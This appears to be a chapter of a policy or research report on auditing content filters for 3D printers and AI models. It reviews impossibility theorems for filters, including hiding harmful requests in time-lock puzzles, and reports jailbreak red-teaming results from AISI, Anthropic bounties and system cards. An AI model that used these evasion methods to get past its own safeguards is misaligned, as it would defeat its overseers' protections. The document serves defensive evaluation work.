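Since distance is the wrong measure, designers might instead try to build a filter that classifies content by what it means or does. Two groups of researchers have proved limits on such filters, mostly those around large language models. Their theorems are correct, but each depends on premises that some real filters don't satisfy.

Glukhov, Shumailov and colleagues (2023), in *LLM Censorship*, start with filters that judge computer programs by what the programs do. They apply Rice's theorem, a result from 1953 about what computers can decide. It has three premises:

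- The filter has to handle every possible program, including programs that can use unlimited time and memory.
- Its rule permits some behaviours and prohibits others, and depends only on behaviour, whatever the program's text looks like.
- It must give the right answer every time.

No algorithm can correctly decide, for every program, whether it is harmful. Glukhov and colleagues acknowledge that this theorem does not strictly apply to real computers, which have limited memory. It also doesn't apply to a filter that is allowed to make mistakes. Such a filter could reject every program that it can't show to be harmless, but it would also reject many good ones.

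Their second theorem allows for limited lengths and concerns a filter that sees only a model's answers. It assumes that:

- If a text is prohibited, any reversible rewriting of it is prohibited too when the reader knows how to reverse it.
- The model can carry out whatever rewriting the user asks for.
- The filter doesn't know which rewritings the user can reverse.

Under these assumptions, any harmless-looking answer could be a rewritten version of a prohibited one. A filter that has to catch every such case must therefore block all answers, and if it permits any answer, it has to permit them all.

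This conclusion is stronger than it sounds, because the first assumption requires the filter to treat an answer as prohibited if it *might* be a disguise, even when the user asked for a poem and received one. A filter that also sees the request can often tell whether the answer is a disguise, and Glukhov and colleagues say that the strict result doesn't cover filters that look at requests and answers together. They give no impossibility proof of this kind for filters on requests, and they did not study filters that examine the model's internal workings. In 2023 they also doubted that models could reliably follow complicated rewriting instructions, but models have improved a great deal since then, so that doubt is much less reassuring now.

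Despite the theorem, a program can exactly check rules about form, such as a ban on particular words. An operator can also limit the model to a list of approved requests and answers, which is safe but removes most of the model's usefulness. Glukhov and colleagues recommend treating the problem as one of computer security, with controls on who may use the model and for what. They also warn that a user may be able to combine several permitted answers into something prohibited. A proof about individual answers would not cover the combination.

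### When the model has more computing power than the filter

A misuse classifier has to be cheap, because it runs on every request, and it is usually much smaller than the model it protects. Ball, Gluch and colleagues (2026), in *Computational Barriers to Filtering for AI Alignment*, prove that this difference can be fatal. Their main theorem concerns a filter on requests and has four premises:

- Time-lock puzzles exist. Such a puzzle hides a message until somebody has done a set amount of computation, and using more computers in parallel doesn't speed this up. Cryptographers have good candidates, but their security rests on unproved assumptions.
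- The filter runs much faster than the model.
- The filter's developers may put questions to the model, but the filter can't use the model's weights, the learned numbers that determine its behaviour.
- Harmless requests vary widely, and the filter must let nearly all of them through.

Given these premises, at least one model will act on harmful requests that no such filter can tell from harmless ones. The proof hides the harmful request in a puzzle, inside what looks like an ordinary request. The model has enough time to solve the puzzle, but the filter doesn't. Training the filter on more examples won't help, because it can't learn to tell harmful requests from harmless ones without solving the puzzle.

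The headline of Quanta Magazine's *Cryptographers Show That AI Protections Will Always Have Holes* (2025) overstates the theorem. The theorem shows that such a model exists, and the proof constructs one that searches for hidden puzzles and follows the instructions in them. In an earlier version of *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* (2025), Ball, Gluch and colleagues concede that this model may be contrived. They reply that vulnerabilities that first looked contrived have led to real thefts. They also argue that an outside body imposing a filter would need it to work with every model, so one counterexample is enough to rule that out.

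That answer works well against a certificate for a filter alone, with no model named. It is weaker against a certificate for a filter in front of a specific model, because the assessor can then ask whether that model behaves like the one in the proof.

Ball and colleagues also ran a small experiment with two real filters. Of 1,097 known jailbreak prompts, 34% got past Llama Guard 2 and 79% got past ShieldGemma. Disguises inspired by the theory raised these figures to up to 88% and 92%. Both filters are small, older models, and an attack succeeds only if the model behind the filter also understands the request and answers it. The experiment suggests that the gap in computing power is a practical weakness, but it can't show how often larger filters would fail.

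Giving the filter more computing power removes the second premise. The 2025 version also has theorems against stronger filters, but they assume that the model shares a secret key with the attacker or publishes a key that the attacker uses. An operator who trusts its own model can reasonably set these theorems aside. A filter as large as the model would be expensive, and Ball and colleagues ask who would then make sure that the filter itself works as intended. Letting the filter read the model's internal workings removes the third premise. Ball and colleagues draw a similar lesson for governments, arguing that auditors should have access to a model's weights.

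A separate theorem limits filters on answers, even those with more computing power than the model. It depends on the premise that harm is hard to judge. Computing the true measure of harm may take far longer than the filter has, as with a business plan whose bad effects appear only years later. Ball and colleagues accept that a filter on answers is easy to build where harm is easy to recognise. This favours filters with narrow tasks, because plain instructions for making a known weapon are much easier to recognise than a subtly harmful plan, provided the answer reaches the filter undisguised.

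These theorems barely apply to a 3D printer, because it follows the movement code it receives and does not interpret requests. A filter on the manufacturer's server could easily use more computation on a job than the printer does. So neither group has ruled out a reliable detector for gun files. A proof of reliability still needs a definition, in terms a computer can check, of which shapes would work as a gun part.

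## How can an auditor measure the effort a bypass takes?

An auditor can measure how much work it takes to defeat a filter, though nobody can show that a filter is undefeatable. The auditor can then certify that an attacker with specified knowledge, tools and time tried to get prohibited content past a particular version of the filter and failed. A trial and an honest record of it are enough to support this claim, but they could not show that a printer is undefeatable, as Washington demands.

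Laboratories have tested safes, smart cards and face-recognition systems this way for years, and their methods differ in ways that matter for filters.

### Minutes of work on a safe

UL, an American testing company, rates burglary-resistant safes under its standard UL 687. Each class specifies the testers' tools, their working time and the sides they attack. In the classes listed by UL (2009), testers attack the door and front of a TL-15 safe with ordinary tools for 15 minutes, and all six sides of a TXTL-60X6 safe with tools, torches and explosives for 60 minutes.

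The standard also defines a successful break-in. For the TL classes, testers must open the door or cut a six-square-inch hole through it, according to Security Safe Store's *Burglary Rating Classification*. Dean Safe's *Truth About TL Ratings* lists picking tools, carbide drills and power saws among their equipment. These testers know far more than most burglars. The retailer Safe and Vault Store says they have the manufacturing blueprints and may take a safe apart beforehand to see how it works.

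A "TL-30" label on a safe means that experts with the plans and a known set of tools worked on the door for half an hour and failed. The testers did not attack the back of the safe, so the label doesn't cover it.

UL rates safes by net working time, which includes only the time a tool is touching the safe and excludes days spent studying the blueprints. This measure works poorly for filters because an attacker spends most of the time studying the filter, and running the finished attack may take seconds. An auditor therefore has to count every hour from the start of preparation.

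The other difference is that delaying an attacker protects a safe more than it protects a filter. If a safe resists for half an hour, the police may arrive in that time, and a burglar who opens it still has to start again on the next one. No police are on their way to someone testing gun files on a printer at home, and once that person succeeds, everyone else can copy the result. The effort a bypass takes protects a filter only if it is more than attackers are willing to make, or if the operator notices them and cuts them off before they succeed.

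### Points for an attack on a smart card

Common Criteria, an international framework for certifying the security of computer products, replaces minutes with points. Evaluators look for ways to attack the product and score each one on five factors, which EURO-MILS's *Addendum to CEM* calls the essential criteria of an attack. GlobalPlatform (2026), a standards body for secure chips, gives the ends of several of the scales. With the main steps from the method itself, ISO/IEC 18045, they run as follows:

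| Factor | Lowest | In between | Highest |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Time | Up to a day: 0 | Up to a week: 1; a month: 4; two months: 7 | Over six months: 19 |
| Expertise | Layman: 0 | Proficient: 3; expert: 6 | Several kinds of expert: 8 |
| Knowledge of the product | Public: 0 | Restricted: 3; sensitive: 7 | Critical: 11 |
| Access | Unlimited: 0 | Easy: 1; moderate: 4 | Difficult: 10 |
| Equipment | Standard: 0 | Specialised: 4; custom-built: 7 | Several custom-built items: 9 |

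The evaluators add up the points. A product open to an attack that scores below 10 earns no rating for resistance, because even the weakest attacker the scheme recognises could carry out that attack. If the easiest attack scores 10 to 13, the product resists attackers of "basic" potential. The next bands begin at 14, 20 and 25, and a product in the top band resists attackers of "high" potential.

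Suppose an expert takes three weeks to find a way to alter gun files so that a printer's filter misses them. The expert uses an ordinary computer, a printer bought in a shop and a technical manual that the maker gives only to repair firms. The attack scores 4 for time, 6 for expertise, 3 for knowledge and 0 for access and equipment. The total of 13 puts the filter in the lowest rated band.

If the expert posts an altered file, a person who downloads it needs only minutes and no skill, private knowledge or special equipment, so that person's effort scores 0.

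The smart card industry ran into the same problem, and its evaluators score the two stages of an attack separately, then add the points. The Joint Interpretation Library's *Application of Attack Potential to Smartcards and Similar Devices* (2020) distinguishes identification (working out the attack for the first time) from exploitation (carrying it out again, perhaps with a script from the internet). In GlobalPlatform's summary, more than four months of work scores 6 points for identification and 10 for exploitation, presumably because every later attacker would need that long too.

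Adding the identification and exploitation scores makes sense for a smart card if the attacker must obtain and work on each victim's card. It makes less sense for a filter, because a very high identification score can make the total high even when the exploitation score is zero. GlobalPlatform's slides call the scaling of attacks "catastrophic", and also note that connected devices often receive regular patches, whereas smart cards often can't. An auditor of content filters should report both scores, never only their sum.

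### Why an average hides the weak spot

A face-recognition system has to distinguish a living person from a photograph, a video or a mask. The international standard for testing this, ISO/IEC 30107-3 (*Information technology — Biometric presentation attack detection — Part 3*, 2023), covers methods, reporting and a classification of known types of attack.

The biometric testing standard's most useful rule for content filters is that the tester calculates a separate success rate for each type of attack, but a single rejection rate across all genuine users, as the online guide *ISO 30107* explains. Suppose a laboratory tries five types of fake face 100 times each, and they succeed 0, 0, 1, 1 and 48 times. The average success rate is 10%. A developer could halve that average by adding five more types that never work to the test, but the report would still include the 48% rate, which is the one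 an attacker would care about.

The same rule would have changed the headline result of the MLCommons jailbreak benchmark, where the most effective attacks worked nearly twice as often as attacks did on average.

Reporting results separately for each type of attack takes more tests. If each type needs the 299 tries without a miss that the zero-miss rule requires, ten types need almost 3,000. Fake faces of the same type also vary in quality, so a tester who makes poor masks will get misleadingly good results. According to an outline of ISO's *Information technology — Biometric presentation attack detection — Part 3* (2023), the standard addresses both problems and recommends repeated rounds of testing to find out which fakes work.

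The ISO/IEC 30107-3 standard sets no pass mark and no levels of difficulty. VU Security's *ISO/IEC 30107-3*, a page from an identity company, calls believing otherwise the industry's most repeated mistake. The levels that vendors advertise come from a testing laboratory, iBeta, which groups attacks by the time, skill, equipment and money needed to make the fake. A regulator of filters could divide the work the same way, with a standards body defining the measurement and the regulator choosing the level.

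### Hours to a universal jailbreak

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government organisation that tests leading AI models, has done the most to apply this kind of thinking to misuse classifiers. AISI's *Principles for safeguard evaluation*, from February 2025, sets out five steps for developers:

1. State what the safeguards must achieve, which attackers they must stop and what the developer is assuming.
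2. List the safeguards, including those that keep attackers off the system and those that keep the other safeguards working over time.
3. Gather evidence, for instance from red teams, test collections and automated attacks. Outsiders should either produce some of it or assess it.
4. Plan regular reassessment, because new jailbreaks appear.
5. Decide whether the evidence and the plan are enough, and give the reasoning to outsiders to criticise.

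Like Ofcom's audit, the five steps set no required figure, but they start with a threat model, which Ofcom's sample questions omit. AISI published a template with the paper, *Principles for evaluating misuse safeguards of frontier AI systems*. AISI's *Making safeguard evaluations actionable* gives an example of how to turn the results into a safety case, a structured argument that a system is safe enough.

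AISI's red team poses as an attacker and records how much expert time it takes to develop a universal jailbreak. AISI counts an attack only if it works across a range of malicious requests and produces answers nearly as accurate as those of a similar model with no safeguards. This excludes attacks that work on only one request and attacks that get past the filter but garble the answer.

| What AISI compared | Less resistant | More resistant |
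| --- | --- | --- |
| Two leading systems released six months apart, biological requests | 10 minutes | Over 7 hours |
| One model, other harmful requests and biological requests | About 10 minutes | About 5 hours |
| Recent models from different companies | About 30 minutes | About 5 hours |

The top row comes from AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published in December 2025, and the others come from *State of Jailbreaks* (Davies, 2025), a talk by a member of the institute. AISI had by then found a universal jailbreak in every system it had tested. Open-weight models, which anyone can download and alter, were about fifteen times easier to break than closed ones.

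The improvement seems to come from the money and work companies put into safeguards. AISI found almost no relation between how capable a model was and how well it resisted attack, and credits the gains to extra classifiers, special training and quick repairs. Differences within a single model support this: its makers had protected it heavily against biological requests and lightly against everything else. The hours needed to bypass a model's safeguards on one subject therefore don't show how long a bypass would take on another.

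In 2026, AISI needed six hours to develop a universal jailbreak of the cyber safeguards on OpenAI's GPT-5.5, according to The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests*. The jailbreak worked on every malicious cyber request that OpenAI had supplied. OpenAI then updated its safeguards several times, but AISI could not verify the final version. The six-hour figure therefore describes only the earlier safeguards, and an auditor who gave credit for the updates would have had to rely on OpenAI's own account of them.

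Under Common Criteria, AISI's times of ten minutes and seven hours would both score 0, despite the fortyfold difference, because both are under a day. One expert working from public information scores 6 in total, which is too low for any rating. If the attack needed several kinds of expert (8) and some restricted information (3), the total would be 11, enough for the lowest rated band. The scale suits products that an attacker may have to study for months. EURO-MILS wrote its addendum to adapt the values to one kind of computer system, and anyone scoring content filters would have to do the same, with much finer steps at the bottom.

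### What did 3,000 hours of attacks on one classifier find?

Anthropic has published the most detailed trials of a single filter. *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), by Mrinank Sharma and colleagues, describes classifiers that screen both the user's request and the model's answer. The company writes a "constitution", a plain-language list of permitted and prohibited kinds of content, and a language model uses it to generate training examples.

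Anthropic first offered a bounty of up to $15,000 to anyone who could beat the system. Participants received ten prohibited questions and had to find one jailbreak that got detailed answers to all ten. Over two months, 183 people spent an estimated 3,000 hours or more trying, and none succeeded. But the prototype refused too many harmless requests and cost too much to run for Anthropic to sell it, and a filter that blocks nearly everything would also withstand 3,000 hours of attempts.

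The company then built a more practical version and tested it automatically with 10,000 generated jailbreak prompts. The classifiers reduced the share of prompts that succeeded from 86% to 4.4%. They also raised the refusal rate on ordinary traffic by 0.38 percentage points and increased the computing needed to run the model by 23.7%.

In February 2025, Anthropic put a demonstration online for a week and invited the public to get through eight levels of questions about chemical weapons. The 339 participants spent about 3,700 hours and held more than 300,000 conversations. Four people passed all eight levels, and Anthropic judged that one of them had found a universal jailbreak. Anthropic paid out $55,000.

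Testers spent roughly the same number of hours on both trials, but found no universal jailbreak in the first and one in the second. The filter, questions, prizes and participants all differed between the trials. On a certificate, the first result would look excellent and the second rather poor, but the second came from a filter much closer to a usable product. An auditor should therefore report a false positive rate with any effort figure, as with a detection rate.

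AISI attacked these classifiers too. Davies says that his team found several attacks, reported them and worked with Anthropic on the repairs.

The successor, *Constitutional Classifiers++* by Hoagy Cunningham and colleagues, came out in January 2026. It describes a system that evaluates each answer together with the conversation that led to it. Lightweight classifiers screen every exchange and pass only suspicious ones to more demanding classifiers, so the system uses about one-fortieth of the compute needed to run the demanding classifiers on everything. It refused 0.05% of ordinary traffic. In 1,700 hours and 198,000 attempts, red teams found one serious weakness but no universal jailbreak.

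This is a better result than either of the 2025 trials, because one system now combines few refusals with strong resistance. But in February, AISI announced an automated attack that generates universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems.

### Reading the latest system cards

The system cards that AI companies publish with each major model now include long accounts of attempts to break the safeguards. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that four outside companies found no jailbreak that met its severity criteria. The testers could see which stage of the defences had blocked each attempt, which ordinary users can't. They had also worked on earlier OpenAI models, so they knew the policies and had attacks to build on.

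To meet the criteria, a jailbreak had to get the model to do things the policy prohibits without making it much worse at them. For cyberattacks, the testers measured this on ExploitBench, a set of hacking tasks. This definition of success is sensible and close to AISI's. But the card omits how many hours the four companies worked, how many people they used and what they earned, so a reader can't tell whether the search was thorough or brief.

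OpenAI's internal testers found new jailbreaks, some of which got the model to help write exploits (programs that take advantage of a security flaw). The company says it then added defences against them. These testers could read the model's private reasoning and the safeguards' internal policies. The outside testers may have been attacking a version that OpenAI had already repaired, so the two results don't conflict, but they suggest that testers with deeper access find more jailbreaks.

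The card's tests of long conversations come close to the measure an auditor would want. OpenAI plots success against the number of attempts the attacker is allowed, and the model passes at *n* attempts only if it gives no unsafe help in any of them. The curve shows how quickly the defence fails as attempts increase. The tests left out the production classifiers, so they describe one layer of the defence rather than the whole filter.

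An auditor should send the plain requests before timing the search for a bypass, because some may get through without one. SecureBio, another outside evaluator, tested Astra on biology requests with safeguards on. Astra refused 82.9% of the requests that SecureBio thought it should refuse, up from 66.2% for the previous model, and allowed 95.3% of the harmless ones, down from 99%. Some of the 17% that it failed to refuse may reflect disagreement about which requests should be refused, and SecureBio had noted in its review of the earlier model that answers vary a good deal in how risky they are. AISI has also seen models answer some malicious requests directly.

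Claude Fable 5 complicates the measurement because, according to Anthropic, an older model, Opus 4.8, answers in its place when its classifiers detect a cyber request. A tester who gets a helpful answer has to find out which model wrote it, since help from the weaker model may mean the filter worked. The classifiers also had a visible drawback, as they triggered on 42% of a benchmark called FrontierBench, a figure that fell to 5% with the later Opus 5, according to thezvi's *Claude Opus 5*. An auditor would need those percentages to compare the hours an attacker spends on the two systems.

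### How steady is an expert hour?

Davies calls the time AISI takes to break a model a "pretty rough metric" and says the institute is working on better ones. The metric is rough partly because a few attempts give an imprecise estimate of the average time. If an expert has the same chance of success in every hour of work, a single attempt that takes seven hours is consistent with an average over many attempts of about 2 to 280 hours (a 95% confidence interval). If five separate teams average seven hours, the range narrows to between 3 and 22 hours.

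Comparisons between systems are even less precise. On the same assumption, one result of 10 minutes and one of 7 hours barely rule out that the two systems are equally hard to break. The real difference is probably large, because the 10-minute attack was already public and the 7-hour one had to be new. But that evidence is separate from the ratio of the times, and two trials are far too few to support a figure as precise as "40 times harder" on a certificate.

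People also differ greatly in how well they can bypass a filter. Only 4 of the 339 participants in Anthropic's demonstration passed every level. An auditor who hired ten of the 339 at random would have had an 89% chance of getting none of those four. Professional red teams are better than a random draw, but an auditor can't easily tell how much better.

For the same reason, total hours can be misleading. The bounty's 3,000 hours equal about a year and a half of full-time work, but the 183 participants averaged only 16 hours each, and many probably tried the same familiar methods. One specialist working for a year and a half would get much further, and a state weapons programme could employ several.

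UL limits variation by testing TL-15 safes with the same tools and usually the same group of engineers, according to Safe and Vault Store. Returning teams make results easier to compare from year to year, and they build up the kind of familiarity that OpenAI describes. They can also settle into habits that a maker learns to defend against, so at least one team should be new each time. Having every team also attack an older filter of known difficulty would help the auditor spot a team that is unusually slow, such as one that needs 30 hours to break a filter that others broke in 5.

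Testers with a copy of the classifier may find in a day a bypass that would take an outsider a month, so their hours understate the effort a real attacker needs. This may seem unfair to the maker, but a certificate is safer understating the effort than overstating it, because secrets leak, employees leave, and the owner of a printer has the filter at home. If testers with full access find no bypass, the result also covers attackers with less access, whereas testers without that access may fail only because they couldn't see how the filter worked. Makers who object can pay for a second team with ordinary access, and the certificate can give both figures.

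Effort is harder to measure when the search for a bypass is automated, and GPU-hours (hours on one AI chip, converted to a standard chip model) are no more consistent a unit than human hours. OpenAI spent over 700,000 GPU-hours searching automatically for universal jailbreaks of GPT-5.6, according to an earlier system card. For Astra, it reports about 200,000 for one measured part of the search, counting only the chips that ran the model under attack. The smaller number need not mean less testing, because the count is partial and OpenAI says its attacking software has become more efficient.

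Effort ratings go out of date as attack tools improve. A safe rated for 30 minutes against one generation of power saws may last 10 against the next. Tools for attacking filters improve much faster than saws, and they can be free to copy. If software can now do what took an expert seven hours, an old certificate that lists seven expert hours overstates the effort a bypass takes. Money is a better unit because it covers both wages and computing, but the certificate still needs to state when the price was estimated.

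Bounties measure effort badly when the prize is small. In April 2026, OpenAI offered $25,000 for the first universal jailbreak of GPT-5.5's biology safeguards in one of its products, with smaller awards for partial success, according to Failure First's *AI Safety Research Digest* (2026). The attack had to get through five questions from a fresh conversation without alerting the moderation system, and testing ran for three months. If 200 equally skilled people enter and there is an even chance that one of them wins the main prize, each can expect to earn an average of $62.50 from it, which pays for well under an hour of an expert's time. People who enter anyway do so for fun, reputation or principle, and some of them are very good. But an unclaimed prize doesn't show that a bypass takes much effort, because the people able to find one may have decided it wasn't worth their time.

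With an hourly wage, testers' pay doesn't depend on luck, but they have less reason to search hard because they earn the same whether or not they find a bypass. The obvious remedy is to pay a fee for the work plus a bonus for finding a bypass. The filter's maker shouldn't choose the team or pay it directly, for the same reason that companies shouldn't choose their own examiners.

### A requirement for one printer filter

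A fixed time limit makes such a test practical. The European standard EN 17640, *Fixed-time cybersecurity evaluation methodology for ICT products* (2022), defines the skills evaluators need and estimates the work in each task, so everyone knows beforehand how long the evaluation will take. A requirement for the gun-blueprint detector in a printer might use the same approach. The figures below are invented.

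| Element | Requirement |
| --- | --- |
| Attackers | Three teams from separate companies, each with an engineer experienced in 3D design and a machine-learning specialist; one team is new to the product |
| Access | Two printers, the technical documentation and a copy of the classifier that displays its scores |
| Budget for each team | 160 working hours, including preparation; $5,000 of computing; any tool on general sale, including AI models |
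| Targets | 20 prohibited files that the maker has never seen |
| Bypass | One method that gets at least 10 of the 20 past the filter, with parts that a licensed gunsmith confirms would work |
| False alarms | No more than 0.01% of ordinary print jobs, at the same threshold |
| Payment | $150 an hour, plus $30,000 for the first bypass |
| Pass | No team finds a bypass |

The attack test costs up to $117,000, made up of $72,000 in wages, at most $15,000 for computing and a $30,000 bonus. For a printer model that sells 50,000 units, that is about $2.34 per printer. A small company that sells a few hundred printers could not afford the test, but several small companies could license the same filter and share the cost, provided the filter ran identically on all their printers.

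The definition of a bypass is the part most open to argument, because it lets the filter miss up to nine of the 20 files, and a person who wants any working gun needs only one. The definition allows these misses because the maker can correct them. When a single altered file turns up online, the maker can add it to the filter's list of known designs, and printers that install the update will then reject it. A method that works on most files is harder to counter because people can use it to produce new files faster than the list can grow. This reasoning doesn't hold if owners don't update their printers, and for printers that never connect to the internet, a regulator should set the limit at one file. In either case, the certificate should give the number of single files that got through and the hours each one took.

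The test has no separate stage for unskilled users, because anyone can print a gun file once it has been altered. Some attacks on an AI model take skill to repeat, so an auditor would want to give any bypass to a few novices and time them.

If one of the teams finds a bypass after 90 hours, the filter fails, and the maker can repair it and apply again. The second test needs fresh target files and at least one fresh team, and the certificate has to mention the first result. Otherwise a maker could keep applying until three teams happened to find no bypass.

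If the repaired filter passes, the auditor can certify that six people with full access worked for 480 hours in the spring of 2027, using the tools on sale at the time, and found no general bypass at a false positive rate of 0.01%. A competitor that passes the same test in 2029 will have withstood better tools, even though both certificates list the same number of hours. The next section discusses what those hours imply about bypasses that nobody has found.

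## What can testing say about bypasses nobody has found?

In the invented printer test, three teams spent 480 hours on the filter without finding a bypass. A regulator deciding whether to allow the printer on sale would like to know how a fourth team would do, but three failures are weak evidence about that. By the rule for tests with no misses, three failures are compatible with up to a 63% chance that a similar team would succeed. Lowering that limit to 10% would take 29 failed teams in a row.

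### Which claims can a test refute?

Cormac Herley, a security researcher at Microsoft, argues in *Unfalsifiability of security claims* (2016) that no observation can show that a system is secure, however many attacks have failed, because a later one may succeed. A single successful attack is enough to show that it is insecure. Warnings can be just as hard to test. If somebody warns that a six-character password will be guessed but gives no date, years without trouble don't prove the warning wrong.

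Applied to a printer filter, the argument separates claims that look alike:

| Claim | What would refute it | What would support it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Nobody can get past this filter | One bypass | Failed attacks, but no number of them would confirm it |
| A sufficiently determined attacker will get past it | Nothing | One bypass |
| A two-person team with a copy of the classifier and 160 hours has at most a 10% chance of getting past it | Several successes among a few such teams | A long run of failures by such teams |

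Washington's bill came close to requiring the claim in the top row. The claim about determined attackers can't be refuted, because its supporters can always reply that the attackers who failed weren't determined enough. Only the claim in the bottom row gives an auditor something to measure. If it were true, there would be a less than 1% chance of three or more teams out of five succeeding, so three successes would be good grounds for withdrawing it.

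Herley mainly criticizes a different kind of claim, that a system is insecure *unless* it has some particular protection. Nobody can refute this by pointing to a secure system without the protection, since nobody can observe that a system is secure. People therefore keep adding protections in response to new attacks, but never get evidence that would justify removing one. A regulator who adds a requirement after every bypass could end up with a long and expensive standard in the same way. Herley's partial answer is to state when a protection should make a visible difference. For a filter, an auditor could give some teams a version with the protection and others a version without it. If both groups need about the same number of hours to bypass it, the requirement probably isn't worth its cost.

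*Guarantees in Security* (2024) accepts that no method is guaranteed to find the truth about security, and suggests using counterexamples to improve security claims, much as scientists use them to improve theories.

A failed search can still be evidence that no bypass exists. The strength of that evidence depends on how likely the search was to find a bypass if there was one, which statisticians can estimate in several ways. For example, if you search for your keys for an hour without finding them, that is good evidence that they aren't in a small room, but hardly any evidence that they aren't in a warehouse.

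### Estimating what is missing from what is rare

Suppose a red team makes 400 attempts to evade an early, weak version of a filter. The successful attempts fall into 12 kinds of bypass. Four kinds occurred once, two occurred twice, and six occurred more often.

The Good–Turing estimate of the chance that the next attempt reveals a new kind is the number of kinds seen once divided by the number of attempts:

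4 ÷ 400 = 1%

This works because exactly four of the 400 attempts, those behind the four kinds seen once, each revealed a kind that the other 399 missed. An attempt picked at random therefore has a 4 in 400 chance of being one of these, and attempt 401 should have about the same chance of revealing a new kind if the team carries on in the same way.

An estimator devised by the statistician Anne Chao also uses the number of kinds seen twice, and gives the total number of kinds:

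12 + 4² ÷ (2 × 2) = 16

This suggests that four kinds are still missing, but 16 is an estimate of the minimum. The missing 1% could be a single kind that turns up once in 100 attempts, or a thousand kinds that each turn up once in 100,000. Testers can't tell these cases apart from the data. The estimate is also unstable when the numbers are small. If only one kind had turned up twice, with the other counts unchanged, the formula would give 20.

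Capture–recapture comes from counting animals. Biologists catch some fish in a lake, mark them, release them, and see what share of the next catch has marks. For a filter, two red teams work separately. One finds 12 bypasses and the other finds 10, of which 6 are the same. The first team therefore found 6 of the second team's 10, or 60%. If it also found 60% of all the bypasses there are, the total is:

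12 × 10 ÷ 6 = 20

Between them the teams found 16 different bypasses, so about four remain.

All these results depend on how the auditor defines a kind. Suppose 60 of the 400 attempts succeeded. If the auditor treated every successful file as its own kind, there would be 60 kinds seen once, and the Good–Turing estimate would rise from 1% to 15%. The auditor should write down the definition before the test starts, preferably one that treats two attacks as the same kind if the same repair would stop both.

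### What if the search finds nothing?

If the 400 attempts reveal no bypass, no kind has turned up exactly once, so the Good–Turing estimate is zero. That estimate is far too optimistic, because under the rule for tests with no misses, the success rate could still be as high as about 0.75% per attempt.

Software testers have the same problem. They use fuzzers, programs that feed huge numbers of automatically generated inputs to another program to find errors, and a fuzzer may run for a week without finding one. Böhme (2018), in *STADS*, treats fuzzing as a search for new species. Because errors are scarce, he counts paths, which are more common. A path is the route an input takes through the program's code. Any new crash counts as a new path, so the chance of discovering a new path is an upper limit on the chance of discovering a new crash.

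Böhme ran a fuzzer on a widely used image library. After 12 hours and 63.6 million inputs, 447 paths had been taken exactly once, so the chance that the next input would take a new path was about 7 in a million. After a day, that chance was below 1 in a million. After 12 hours, by Chao's method, the fuzzer had found 78% of the paths it could reach; after a day, it had found 98%. It found no crashes in a week, and the path counts make it possible to quantify the remaining risk.

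The number applies only to inputs that this fuzzer can generate. An attacker with a different tool faces different odds.

Liyanage, Böhme and colleagues (2023), in *Reachable Coverage*, tested the accuracy of such estimates by comparing seven estimators, including Chao's, on the number of code blocks a fuzzer can reach. On five small programs, where they could run the fuzzer until it reached everything it was going to reach, all but one of the estimators eventually came within about 15% of the true number. On larger programs the estimates were much worse. After a day on FFmpeg, a video-processing program, the seven estimates ranged from 15,362 to 17,237 blocks, but by the end of the week the fuzzer had reached 22,555.

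The result for gif2png, a small image converter, is more worrying for an auditor. After a day, the fuzzer had reached 486 blocks on average, and all seven estimators put the total at 486, which suggested the search was complete. By the end of the week, the fuzzer had reached 506.

One possible cause is that modern fuzzers build new inputs from earlier ones that reached new code, so the chance of finding a particular error rises during the search. *Estimating Residual Risk in Greybox Fuzzing* (Böhme, Liyanage and Wüstholz, 2021) calls this adaptive bias and offers estimators designed to handle it. Adaptive bias can't be the whole explanation, because Liyanage and colleagues also simulated purely random searches, and the early estimates were still too low. *Evaluating Impact of Coverage Feedback on Estimators for Maximum Reachability in Fuzzing* (Attanayake, Liyanage and colleagues, 2026) is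 a published plan to compare fuzzers that adapt in this way with fuzzers that don't, partly on artificial programs whose correct totals are known in advance.

Good–Turing can also be far too pessimistic, because a single input may open up a whole region of new code (Lee and Böhme, 2025, *Dependency-aware Residual Risk Analysis*). In the paper's example, the 100th input raises the number of blocks seen exactly once from 4 to 1,021. Dividing by 100 gives 10.21, which is impossible for a probability. Lee and Böhme instead count the inputs that contain at least one block seen only once. Three of the 100 inputs do, so the estimate is 3%. On eight real programs, this method had a median error one-fifth as large as Good–Turing's. Similarly, if one long red-team conversation with an AI model exposes five related weaknesses, an auditor should count them as one discovery when making this estimate.

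A filter based on a neural network has no obvious equivalent of paths. The auditor could record which layer of the defence stopped each attempt and why, then count the distinct combinations. But the upper limit holds only if new bypasses usually come with new combinations, which someone would need to check.

### People search less randomly than fuzzers do

The estimates treat attempts as random draws from a fixed collection. Red teams do not choose attempts this way, and the differences mostly make a filter look better than it is.

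Testers tend to find the same bypasses because they read the same papers, try the same public tools and start with whatever worked last time. Suppose a filter has 10 easy bypasses, each of which any given team has a 90% chance of finding, and 100 hard ones, each with a 3% chance. Two teams working separately will find about 12 bypasses each, with about 8 in common, nearly all of them easy. Capture–recapture then gives an estimated total of about 18, when the true number is 110.

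The estimate can also be too high if the teams divide up the work. If the teams with 12 and 10 bypasses had agreed to attack different parts of the filter, they might have found only one in common, and the estimate would have been 120. If they had found none in common, the method would have given no estimate.

Attackers also copy each other. Suppose one member of the red team finds a bypass and tells the others, who all try it. That kind of bypass has now been seen eight times instead of once. If this happens to all four kinds seen once, the Good–Turing estimate falls from 1% to zero, although nobody has explored anything new. An auditor can avoid this by counting only independent discoveries, which means keeping testers apart or at least recording who told whom.

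Finally, the collection of attempts changes as attack tools improve. An estimate based on last year's attempts may have been accurate for the techniques used then, but attackers now search for bypasses differently.

### Forecasting from near misses

An AI model's answers are partly random, so a request that it refuses 999 times may still get a harmful answer on the thousandth try. Testers can estimate the chance of a harmful answer before they see one. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, call this chance the request's elicitation probability. They estimate it for each request in a small test and use the highest values to forecast how high it will be for the worst request in a much larger set.

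The forecast relies on a regularity in those highest values. If *p* is the elicitation probability that only one request in *n* reaches, then −ln *p* tends to shrink by a constant factor each time *n* grows tenfold. In an invented example, a tester tries 1,000 requests:

| One request in… | Elicitation probability | −ln *p* | Source |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 100 | 0.01% | 9.21 | Measured |
| 1,000 | 0.1% | 6.91 | Measured |
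| 10,000 | 0.6% | 5.18 | Forecast |
| 100,000 | 2% | 3.89 | Forecast |

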